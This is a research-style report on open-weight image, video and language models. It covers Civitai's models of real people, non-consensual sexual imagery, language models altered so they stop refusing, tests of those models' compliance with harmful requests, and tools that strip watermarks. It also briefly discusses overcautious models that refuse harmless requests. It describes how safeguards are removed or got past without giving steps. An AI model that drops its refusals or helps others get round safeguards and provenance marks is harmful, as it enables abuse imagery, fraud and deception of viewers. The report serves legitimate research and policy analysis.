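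Demand for less restricted models can reinforce itself. People whose requests other models refuse move to a base model that allows more, and some of them make add-ons, tutorials and interfaces for it. Many of these are also useful for ordinary requests, so more people join and contribute. The rise in downloads and stars gives the model's developers a reason to make the next model just as permissive. This can happen even if most users don't care about restrictions, as long as the early and active ones do.

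Civitai's design contributes to this loop. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the site displays large sample pictures for each model, so visitors can quickly see what it does, and lets users rate, like and comment on models. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that creators add popular tags such as "sexy" to get their work noticed, although Civitai does not disclose how tags affect visibility. The site also had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models.

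Developers pay attention to adoption figures. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that the original Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, had passed 33,000 GitHub stars in less than two months. The company told the US Congress in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) that developer interest had, by some measures, grown faster than for any recent open software project. It clearly used these numbers to promote itself. It is harder to establish whether they changed what the company built, and its release history is the best evidence.

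### Stable Diffusion's filters

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ran it on its own servers. The company removed explicit pictures from the training data and checked prompts and finished images. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier that was on by default, with settings that users could "readily" adjust. According to a copy of the project's original page on Hugging Face, this filter and a hidden watermark were in the sample script, a short program for running the model, and not in the weights.

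Stable Diffusion was also trained on loosely filtered web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that this training data, together with open weights and weak safeguards, made Stable Diffusion the main tool for non-consensual intimate imagery. They know of no evidence that people widely used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular individuals. DALL-E 2 was a strong model for its time, so quality alone evidently did not attract these users. But Stable Diffusion was also free and easy to modify, so the comparison doesn't show how much its weak filter mattered.

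Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote that "you can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", because people could combine the two. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported accusations of censorship, and a group that made adult models planned a crowdfunding campaign for unrestricted models. Mostaque replied that users could still add adult content through fine-tuning, and compared the model to a pizza base on which the community could put its own toppings.

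The company also changed the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a written prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned the names of many celebrities and artists, but the new one had not. Prompts asking for the style of a popular game artist no longer gave users the results they expected, although Mostaque said the company had not removed artists' work. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits. Users lost adult content, famous faces and favourite styles in a single release, so it is difficult to tell which loss mattered most.

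Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company explained that the first filter had removed so many ordinary pictures of people that the model drew people less well. The new setting still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. User complaints changed the model within weeks, but the company presented the change as a way to get better pictures of people, not as a return to adult content.

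It is less clear whether Stability AI trained its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, on adult material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* suggests that the company went back to doing so. The company's technical report gave no details about such material, so the evidence is mainly that users made many adult add-ons for SDXL. But users could also have taught SDXL what it lacked. Stability AI says that it tested a later model, Stable Diffusion 3, with a British police unit before release, and that it trains models further to remove harmful abilities it finds. If the company did loosen its rules for SDXL, it did not continue to loosen them.

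### The Oxford study of models of real people

Hawkins and two Oxford colleagues studied what people built on these base models. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", a tag that creators almost always used for photorealistic models of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models, four in five of them LoRAs, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, or about 430 per model.

The tag also covered people who are not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 models had tags connected with Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two groups. Most of the women worked in film, television or music, and 14 were adult performers.

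These models came from 2,804 accounts. About half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Money was probably not the main reason people uploaded them, at least on Civitai. Together, the models had received almost 1.5 million units of the site's currency in tips, worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Creators may have earned more from private commissions, which the researchers could not see.

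The researchers then examined a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, excluded those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Just over 2,000 were models of identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. On Civitai, models of women made up about 98% of downloads in this group.

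Judging whether a model was meant for sexual images was harder. Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people, so creators could not show what their models might produce. The researchers instead looked for signs in the metadata, such as the tag "porn" or a description that mentioned sex. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Some creators were more open in their descriptions, and one wrote that they had trained the model on NSFW pictures.

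These signs could mislead in both directions, since a creator might use "sexy" for an actress in an evening dress, and a creator who intended sexual use had good reason to hide it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures with the models, so they could not check what each one could do. Their counts are therefore good evidence of how many models of real people existed, but much weaker evidence of how people used them.

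The number of new celebrity models had been rising since Civitai opened in November 2022. It jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs in the study depicted identifiable people.

Making a LoRA of a real person also took little time and few pictures. The figures of 15 minutes and 20 pictures come from creators and tutorials, though, not the researchers' own tests, and some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures. The 15-minute figure is for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive. Cui and colleagues, writing about video models that need the same amount of memory, think such a card is out of reach for many users. But only the creator of a LoRA needs the equipment to train it, and hundreds of people may then download the result.

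### Forty million images on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models users had published on Civitai by the end of 2024. The share of images with an NSFW rating rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. For at least part of their analysis, they counted everything rated above PG as NSFW, so the 80% probably includes many pictures that are only mildly suggestive. Civitai's ratings come partly from software, and such software wrongly labels pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

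Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 add-ons that Civitai had flagged as depicting a real person, or about 15% of the total. This is very close to the Oxford count, although the two studies are not fully independent because they used the same site, with different labels. Wagner and Cetinic then used three language models to identify the people and kept only the cases where the models agreed. That left 8,243 different people, most of them from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

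The researchers interpret the rise in NSFW images as a self-reinforcing loop, and their data suggest two ways it could work without anyone asking for more sexual content. One is that the models themselves may produce it by default. When the researchers gave the ten most downloaded complete models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", the images mostly showed women nude and often showed men in professional clothes. The difference was greater than in the original Stable Diffusion models. The test was small, with one starting point for each model, but it fits a pattern of popular models producing nudity that users did not request.

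The other way is through captions. Training a LoRA requires a caption for every picture, and most creators use software to write them. The most common captioning programs take their vocabulary from an anime image board with many sexual tags. Among the 40,000 most downloaded models, the researchers could identify the captioning software for about 11,000, and more than 70% of these matched the image board's vocabulary. About half of the models with readable captions included at least one sexual tag.

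However, a loop may not have caused the rising share of NSFW images. As commercial image generators improved, people who wanted ordinary pictures may have left Civitai for them, while people who wanted images that these services refused to make stayed. The share would then rise even if nobody's tastes changed.

Among the 30 most downloaded add-ons, demand for better pictures was at least as visible as demand for sexual ones. About ten were files that steer a model away from common faults, such as badly drawn hands, and one of these was the most popular add-on, with 594,253 downloads. An add-on made for nudification came sixth, with 363,060 downloads, and several others were explicit.

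### Flux and Wan

Flux came from Black Forest Labs, a company whose team included creators of Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs (2024) kept the best version on its own servers and released two others with open weights. It had also arranged for ComfyUI, a popular node-based interface, to support Flux from the first day, so users could keep their familiar software. The company claimed at launch that Flux surpassed DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.0. Outside the company, Ars Technica called the best two versions a significant improvement over SDXL, according to ETCentric's *Black Forest Labs Announces Suite of Text-to-Image Models*.

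The Chinese company Alibaba released the video model Wan 2.1 in four free versions in February 2025 (Alibaba, 2025). The smallest could make a five-second clip in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop, according to Heise's *Alibaba publishes video AI models as open source*. Heise also reported that Wan led VBench, a benchmark for video generators, and was the only open model in its top five.

Hobbyists were making pornography with Wan within about a day of its release, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. One user in a Telegram channel for non-consensual imagery said it was better than HunyuanVideo, a rival open model released a few months earlier, because it could handle more complicated movement. Although the user was praising Wan's quality, the first add-on they mentioned was sexual.

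Unlike the first Stable Diffusion, Wan was trained on filtered data. *Wan* (2025) reports only that the developers scored all the data for sexual content before filtering it, and they did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. The filter may have been weak, or users may have quickly taught the model what it had not learned. *Mixture of Video Experts* reports that Alibaba later released the weights of a successor, Wan 2.2, but no source shows that the model's popularity with makers of pornography influenced the company.

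### Better models or fewer restrictions

These models' popularity may have little to do with restrictions. Users may have moved to whichever open model made the best pictures. One way to test this is to compare how many adult and ordinary add-ons each model attracted, since a better model should attract more of both.

Kamachee and colleagues counted the adult models on Civitai for each generation of Stable Diffusion, including fine-tuned versions and add-ons, and reported the ratio of adult to ordinary models. Dividing the adult count by that ratio gives the approximate number of ordinary models.

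| Generation | Adult models | Adult models per ordinary model | Ordinary models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer adult models than version 1 and about 80 times fewer ordinary ones, so people with no interest in adult content also largely avoided it. The drop was about 2.5 times larger for adult models.

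The missing ordinary models have two possible explanations. Version 2 may have been worse for everybody, since it drew people less well and could not reproduce popular artists' styles or celebrities' likenesses. Or the adult community may have stayed with version 1, and other creators may have stayed because the add-ons and tutorials were there, which would fit the loop. Users' comments support both. One wrote on Reddit that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", while another also listed celebrities and artists among its weaknesses.

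The evidence on Flux suggests that quality attracted users more than looser restrictions did. In the Oxford sample, 29% of Flux models depicted identifiable people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion models, but openly sexual models made up less than 5% of both groups. If users had moved to Flux mainly because it allowed more, the sexual share would probably have risen much more. Hawkins and colleagues credit Flux's better pictures and the low cost of making LoRAs. However, creators often hid sexual purposes, and Flux was only a few months old when the researchers counted.

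*Video Deepfake Abuse* compares ten open video model families by their share of search results, which doesn't measure how many people use them. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of adult videos and 91% of ordinary ones. The gap was much larger on Reddit, where Wan accounted for 40% of the results in adult forums and 16% in general ones. Cui and colleagues traced 66.5% of the AI videos on 4chan to Wan and 42.7% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. Wan clearly leads in adult video, but it also led in ordinary video on Civitai.

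The safeguards developers reported did not predict which video models adult users chose. Wan's developers reported filtering their data. The developers of Mochi 1, another open video model, reported no safeguards against sexual content, yet Mochi 1 accounted for only 0.7% of adult model results on Civitai, compared with 13.6% of ordinary ones. Few restrictions are therefore not enough to attract adult users, although developers who report no safeguards may still have filtered their data.

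xAI deliberately allowed sexual videos on Grok Imagine, a video generator it runs on its own servers. In November 2025, Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the adult results on Reddit, but this was only 0.58 times its share of ordinary results. The ratio for Wan was 1.39. People who make adult content may value being able to change a model and run it privately as much as they value a company's permission, which would favour open weights even when the developers had filtered the training data.

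A fair test would compare two versions of one model with the same design, size and text encoder. The developers would remove adult pictures from one version's training data but keep ordinary pictures of people. They would release both versions on the same day, and independent judges would compare their ordinary pictures without knowing which version made them. If the judges found the two equally good but creators still made fewer adult add-ons for the filtered version, quality could not explain the difference. If ordinary add-ons for the filtered version also fell behind some weeks later, that would be good evidence for the loop.

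Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion come closest to such a pair, but both excluded adult content, and Kamachee and colleagues counted them together. An easier test would be to compare the use of versions 1 and 2 on a site that removes adult content. If creators there avoided version 2 as much as creators elsewhere did, the loss of adult content would be a poor explanation for its failure, unless creators on that site were reusing tools that the adult community had built elsewhere.

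## Language models altered to stop refusing

Developers usually train a language model on a wide range of text before teaching it to refuse certain requests, so a model that declines to write a murder scene is still able to write one. People who download the weights can remove the refusals through further training or by editing the weights directly. They rarely have to teach the model new material, whereas users of a filtered image model may have to teach it what its developers left out.

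### How removal became easier

In 2023, altering a language model to stop refusing took time and expertise. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Free programs can now do the job in a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to be one for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

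Some open-weight models hardly need altering to stop refusing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past one Chinese model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

### Why the counts differ

Nobody keeps a register of altered models, so researchers have to search for them. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories whose name, tags or description contained any word from a list that included "uncensored" and "roleplay", and excluded models that generate images or speech. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

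Searching for words about refusal misses models whose uploaders don't mention it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, addressed this by tracing where models came from. These uploaders often still name the older model they started with and the datasets they trained it on. If the older model never refused and the dataset consists of toxic text, the new model probably doesn't refuse either.

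The researchers collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face and linked each one to whatever it was built from. They labelled 2,436 of the models as uncensored or safety-trained, mainly from the uploaders' descriptions. They then trained a neural network to sort the rest, using each model's description and those of the models and datasets linked to it. It classified about 99% of labelled models correctly, compared with 74% for a simple word search. The network identified 11,598 uncensored models.

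The two counts made by journalists in 2026 are lower than both of these, although people kept uploading altered models.

| Source | Date | What they counted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models that appeared uncensored from their description and origins | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models with one of a list of words in their name, tags or description | 8,608 |
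| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered with one particular method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

The last count comes from Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Both 2026 figures cover a narrower group of models, so they don't show a decline.

The 2025 figures also include models that nobody altered to stop refusing. Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" would find a model trained to play a detective or a wizard, whether or not it refuses requests. Lin and colleagues counted every model without safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without training it to refuse.

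Copies inflate the totals too. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of the models in their study, about three-quarters, were compressed versions of other uncensored models. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the file is smaller and the model can run on an ordinary computer. Without these copies, about 2,950 models remain. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), Lambert and Brand excluded repackaged copies from their count of models built from mainstream ones to avoid this inflation.

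The best evidence of growth comes from counts made with the same method at different times. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. NPR's figure of over 6,000 is up from about 600 in 2024, although some of that tenfold rise may come from people switching from older methods to an easier one.

This growth doesn't necessarily mean that users came to dislike refusals more, because open models of all kinds became more popular. Total downloads of the leading open models rose from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Sokhansanj found that the number of altered models jumped after companies released important new models, and that growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models appeared. People who alter models seem to work on whatever is new, much as Civitai's creators turned to Flux when it came out.

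### What altered models answer

To test whether these models stop refusing, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. DeepSeek's R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them. They covered areas such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese law. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether each model had complied. On a sample of 300 answers, its judgments matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

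On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. The difference was especially large for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing scams, where compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%, and smallest for requests that involved bias. Model size made no consistent difference, and a model with about 14 billion weights came sixth out of the 25. The altered models produced errors or nonsense in only about 3% of their answers.

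The five unmodified models are an imperfect comparison, because they aren't the originals of all 20 altered ones. The 20 also aren't a random sample of the 8,608, because Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from different families that could run on a powerful home computer. Lin and colleagues compared uncensored models more closely with the models they came from, but with only 12 models for each method. Editing the weights raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 12.5% to 68.0%, and further training raised it from 20.6% to 77.6%. The two studies used different requests and different ways of recognising a refusal, but both found a large effect.

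Neither result shows that a criminal could have used the answers. The researchers measured only whether a model answered and how harmful the answer looked, and a model that doesn't refuse can still give wrong instructions.

Some of Sokhansanj's requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules. They included a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty and a social media post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Many people outside China would see a refusal to write either as censorship, so not every answer the test counted as unsafe is evidence of harm.

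### Who supplies the models

In Sokhansanj's data, the five most popular accounts had 60.6% of the 43.1 million downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. One account hosted 1,593 repositories and had 21.5% of the downloads. Most accounts appear to belong to individuals or small teams, not companies. Several of the largest accounts routinely convert and host models, so they may distribute many models that other people altered.

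Sokhansanj sees this concentration as an opportunity, because a platform or community that wants to influence the supply would need to talk to only a few people. The opportunity may be limited, since anyone who has the files can upload them again. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, about a third, were also available on at least one of five other hosting sites.

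Altered models are free and easy to find, but by a rough measure they are still much less popular than the originals. In September 2025 the two largest families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, together had about 650 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. That is roughly 15 downloads for every download of an altered model in Sokhansanj's data, which lacks download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

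Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a program that fetches the same model each night for testing adds one each time. But a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers.

### Services that run on uncensored models

To find such companies, Lin and colleagues collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services, narrowed them down to 188 that appeared to generate uncensored text, and identified the models behind 65. Of these, 52 used at least one model from the researchers' list, and together they used 98 models from it.

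Most of the 52 services in this cybercrime paper were erotic. Thirty-seven offered NSFW role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 NSFW stories, with some offering more than one. Lin and colleagues class the erotic services as malicious along with the hacking ones. In many countries, though, it is not a crime for an adult to exchange sexual fantasies with a chatbot, so not all 52 services are criminal businesses.

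Some of the erotic material was associated with child sexual abuse. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had hosted such characters and scenarios. It had rules against them and had started removing them, but some users implied the same themes without openly breaking the rules.

That service charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 people who said in its Discord group that they had paid, and others may have paid without saying so. About 71% of the 52 services charged for access, and 25 broke the licence of at least one model by using it commercially. There are no figures on whether any of this money reached the people who had altered the models. As with the scammers' face-swap program Haotian, the business depends on making freely available technology easy to use.

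Underground forums provide more direct evidence of criminal use, but less of it. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three forums that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the paid criminal chatbots. The cases NPR describes include a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help making scam calls.

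GitHub, by contrast, has stated that its rule does not in general prohibit uncensored models, and the researchers found 229 open-source applications there that used them. Most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or letting people chat with a model on their own computer. Only 14 met the researchers' definition of malicious, and all were for NSFW role-play or stories.

### Reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse

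People give several legitimate reasons for using these models, including fiction, privacy, security work and irritation at needless refusals. None of the research covered here surveyed users, so the closest evidence is what uploaders write about their models. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions and tags of the 11,598 models in their study for keywords and sorted the models into ten uses, with some models able to fall under several.

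| Use declared by the uploader | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| NSFW role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| NSFW storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
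| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

Fiction of some kind is the most common specific use. The figures probably exaggerate how much of it is sexual, because the researchers' search terms included "NSFW" and "lewd". A novelist who wants help with a murder scene might choose a model from the storytelling, violent or general group, so the table can't be used to count such users. Uploaders who compress a popular model also tend to copy its description, so models that are often repackaged count for more in the table.

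The table has no row for privacy. Privacy alone doesn't explain why anyone would choose an altered model, since an unmodified model that runs on a home computer is just as private. But people who want unrestricted answers often want privacy too. Someone with an embarrassing medical question, for example, may want both a frank answer and no record of the question on a company's server. People who want an uncensored model also have little choice but to download one. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives online access to many companies' models.

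Security work is less common, at 3.6%, but it has a clear need for these models. People who test a company's defences ask the same questions as the criminals they are trying to stop, so a refusal hinders both. Schwartz told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for security research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, but he was disturbed by how cheerfully some altered models encouraged a user who talked about building a bomb.

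Irritation at needless refusals is the hardest reason to measure. It may account for much of the "general uncensored content" group, but so may a wish to produce something harmful without saying what it is. The researchers tested how often models refused unsafe requests, not harmless ones, so their results don't show how often models refuse needlessly.

In August 2026, a company began selling access to an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model, apparently aimed at developers frustrated by the caution of mainstream models, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The company advertises the model for security testing, and the model still won't generate text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that an American firm was selling dangerous abilities without any oversight.

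Other people object to refusals on principle. The developer of one popular removal program told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also worries that powerful people will have unrestricted models while nobody else does. His position is similar to the face-swap developers' argument that forcing restrictions on users is wrong. This is a serious objection to letting a few companies set everyone's limits, but it doesn't address the concern that some people will use an unrestricted model to hurt others.

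A scientist whose 2024 work laid the foundations for the newer removal method told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the resulting models.

### What developers can do about it

Developers could reduce demand for altered models by making their own models refuse fewer harmless requests. Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values, so that they don't need a fully uncensored one. Such a model would still refuse to help with fraud, but some novelists and security testers might use it instead of an altered version. No source here reports a test of this.

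Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, so it cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. To add that knowledge, someone has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more effort than removing refusals.

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026 (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). To measure the effect, Moonshot trained another version with that material included and tested how well both could exploit real software flaws. The version trained on the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released one solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*,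 2026).

The cuts therefore reduced the number of tasks the model could solve by about a tenth. It was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Understanding how software works also helps in finding its flaws, so much of the model's hacking skill probably came from general improvement at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer filtered all of a model's training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The filtering probably covered only the added training data, so the released model may retain whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking.

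Moonshot's results don't show whether the reduction survives further changes to the model. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and Stokel-Walker reported a week later that someone on Hugging Face was already advertising an "unrestricted" version. If that person only removed the refusals, the model might score higher on the hacking test because it attempted more tasks, but it would not regain the missing training. Training it further on hacking material could replace some or all of what was missing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion weights, so further training would be too expensive for most hobbyists, though not for a well-funded company or criminal group.

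Filtering may work better for narrower subjects. Early research suggests that leaving text about making biological weapons out of the training data can make a model less likely to give harmful information, according to NPR. Ordinary users seldom need that knowledge, and it overlaps less with everyday skills than hacking does with programming.

Hobbyists made pornography with the video model Wan soon after its release, despite filtering. They had the pictures they needed to teach a model nudity, whereas reliable instructions for making a biological weapon are much harder to find. That is a reason to expect filtering to work for longer against weapons than against sexual content, although a user who found such instructions could still give them to the model and ask for an explanation.

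Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of altered models before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that people had trouble removing Phi's refusals, perhaps because Microsoft had trained the models specially for reasoning. But none of the 20 altered models in the test was a Phi model, and people may have preferred Qwen, whose share roughly doubled to 32.1% over the same period.

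Filtering training data does little to prevent many harmful uses. Writing a scam letter, a threatening message or propaganda requires only the ability to write well, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model. Refusals remain the main safeguard inside an open-weight model against these requests, and altered versions remove them.

Competition also limits what one developer can achieve. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, almost five percentage points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users who care most about hacking, including legitimate security testers, can download that model instead. Moonshot loses some of those users by filtering, but the public gains little protection unless the makers of comparable open models do the same.

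## Watermarks and detection: who marks output, who removes the mark and what still shows

Removing a model's refusals changes what it will produce but doesn't hide that the output came from a model. Watermarks and provenance metadata can show this if someone adds them and no one removes them.

### How many image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before new EU rules on marking took effect. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one of an obviously fake scene, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They also read each system's documentation and any public code, inspected the files' metadata and ran any available detection software. Nineteen systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark, either a hidden watermark or metadata. Only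 four (8%) gave the fake scene a visible label that the user could not switch off.

The researchers call the marking in those 19 systems adequate, which is generous because five marked only some of their pictures and another six relied entirely on metadata. Users can easily remove metadata, and social media sites often delete it automatically. But the researchers may have missed marks that companies kept secret, and may have lost some metadata when a system had no button for saving the picture.

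Five more systems added a visible label but let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. In 2019, DeepNude's makers similarly charged users for a smaller mark. A label that disappears on payment advertises the paid version, and viewers can't use it to identify pictures made by paying users.

Rijsbosch and colleagues sorted the systems into four scenarios, according to who made the model and who offers it to the public:

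| Scenario | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Visible label, including removable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| An app sends users' requests to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| An open model runs on a Hugging Face page | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| An app or site offers somebody else's model under its own name, without saying which | 15 | 3 | 4 |

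Many large companies that generate pictures also run a search engine or a social network. They probably mark the pictures to avoid filling those services with unlabelled fakes and training their next model on their own output. A small app doesn't get these benefits from a mark.

Open models did badly in the audit even though some of their developers supply a watermark. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include the same open-source watermarking program with some of their models, and it accounted for six of the eight hidden watermarks the researchers found. But many other systems running on the two companies' models had no such mark. As with the first Stable Diffusion, the watermark was in the software around the model, so anyone who wrote a new interface had to remember to add it. None of the five Hugging Face model pages in the sample produced a marked picture, though that sample is small.

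### Who has to add the mark

If a website downloads an open image model and offers it to visitors under its own name, the EU's AI Act requires the website, not the model's developer, to mark the pictures. The duty applies to AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when somebody adds an interface or similar components. The website is both the "provider", which supplies the system under its own name, and the "deployer", which operates it.

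A website may use a mark that the developer built into the model, but it still has to show that the mark works, according to *EU AI Act update*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the European Commission's guidelines. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, says the Commission encourages model developers to include marks but doesn't require them to.

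It is harder to tell who the provider is for demos on Hugging Face. Hugging Face supplies the interface for the small test window on a model's page, but the model's owner controls the model and the settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues think Hugging Face could count as the provider in some of these cases.

They also criticise the law for putting the duty on small app developers when a handful of companies make most of the models. If those companies trained a robust mark into the weights, people who build on the models would have to remove it deliberately, whereas now they can simply forget to add one. This is a good argument because most people keep the default settings. The change would not affect the unmarked open models that people have already downloaded, and a skilled user might train the mark out of a new one.

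### Removal services after Sora 2

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Every video carried provenance metadata and a visible logo, a small cartoon cloud with eyes. Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three, and all of them removed it within seconds. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, called this predictable because somebody had released removal code or a removal service within hours of earlier launches.

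OpenAI also said it could trace videos back to Sora by searching its own records. Removing the logo does not affect this search, but only OpenAI can run it, so it does not help a viewer who finds the clip elsewhere.

In August 2026, Google began letting users leave the visible mark off their AI content while keeping SynthID, its hidden watermark, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. A designer can now get a clean picture that is still traceable. In October, Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone, without an account, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s SynthID AI Detector is Now Freely Available to Everyone* (2026). Journalists can now check suspicious pictures themselves, but people who try to remove the hidden watermark can also check whether they succeeded.

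### Removal repositories in 2026

Anthropic began marking text generated by its chatbot Claude on 2 August 2026 to comply with the EU's rules. A language model often has several suitable next words and chooses among them partly at random. The mark shifts these choices slightly according to a pattern. Readers don't notice, but software that has the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage, even after someone copies the text into another program.

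Developers published tools to remove Claude's watermark within days. One public repository had more than 4,500 stars by 13 August (SC Media, *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update*, 2026). On 17 August the Chinese technology outlet 36氪 reported 11,000 stars for a removal repository, probably the same one (*Claude水印一夜变废纸*, 2026). By 19 August the most popular one had passed 14,000 stars, and US searches for a remover had risen 60% in a week (Stanciuc, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, 2026). Deep-Live-Cam gained 22,000 stars over about ten months of 2026.

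These stars are poor evidence that the tools worked, because Anthropic had not published its detection method and users could not check. SC Media noted that many tools removed only the easier marks, such as metadata, and that some developers admitted they could not yet remove the pattern in the words. The developer of the most popular tool still offered no guarantee a week later. Thousands of people starred a tool before anyone could tell whether it worked, so many of them probably did so out of annoyance with the mark.

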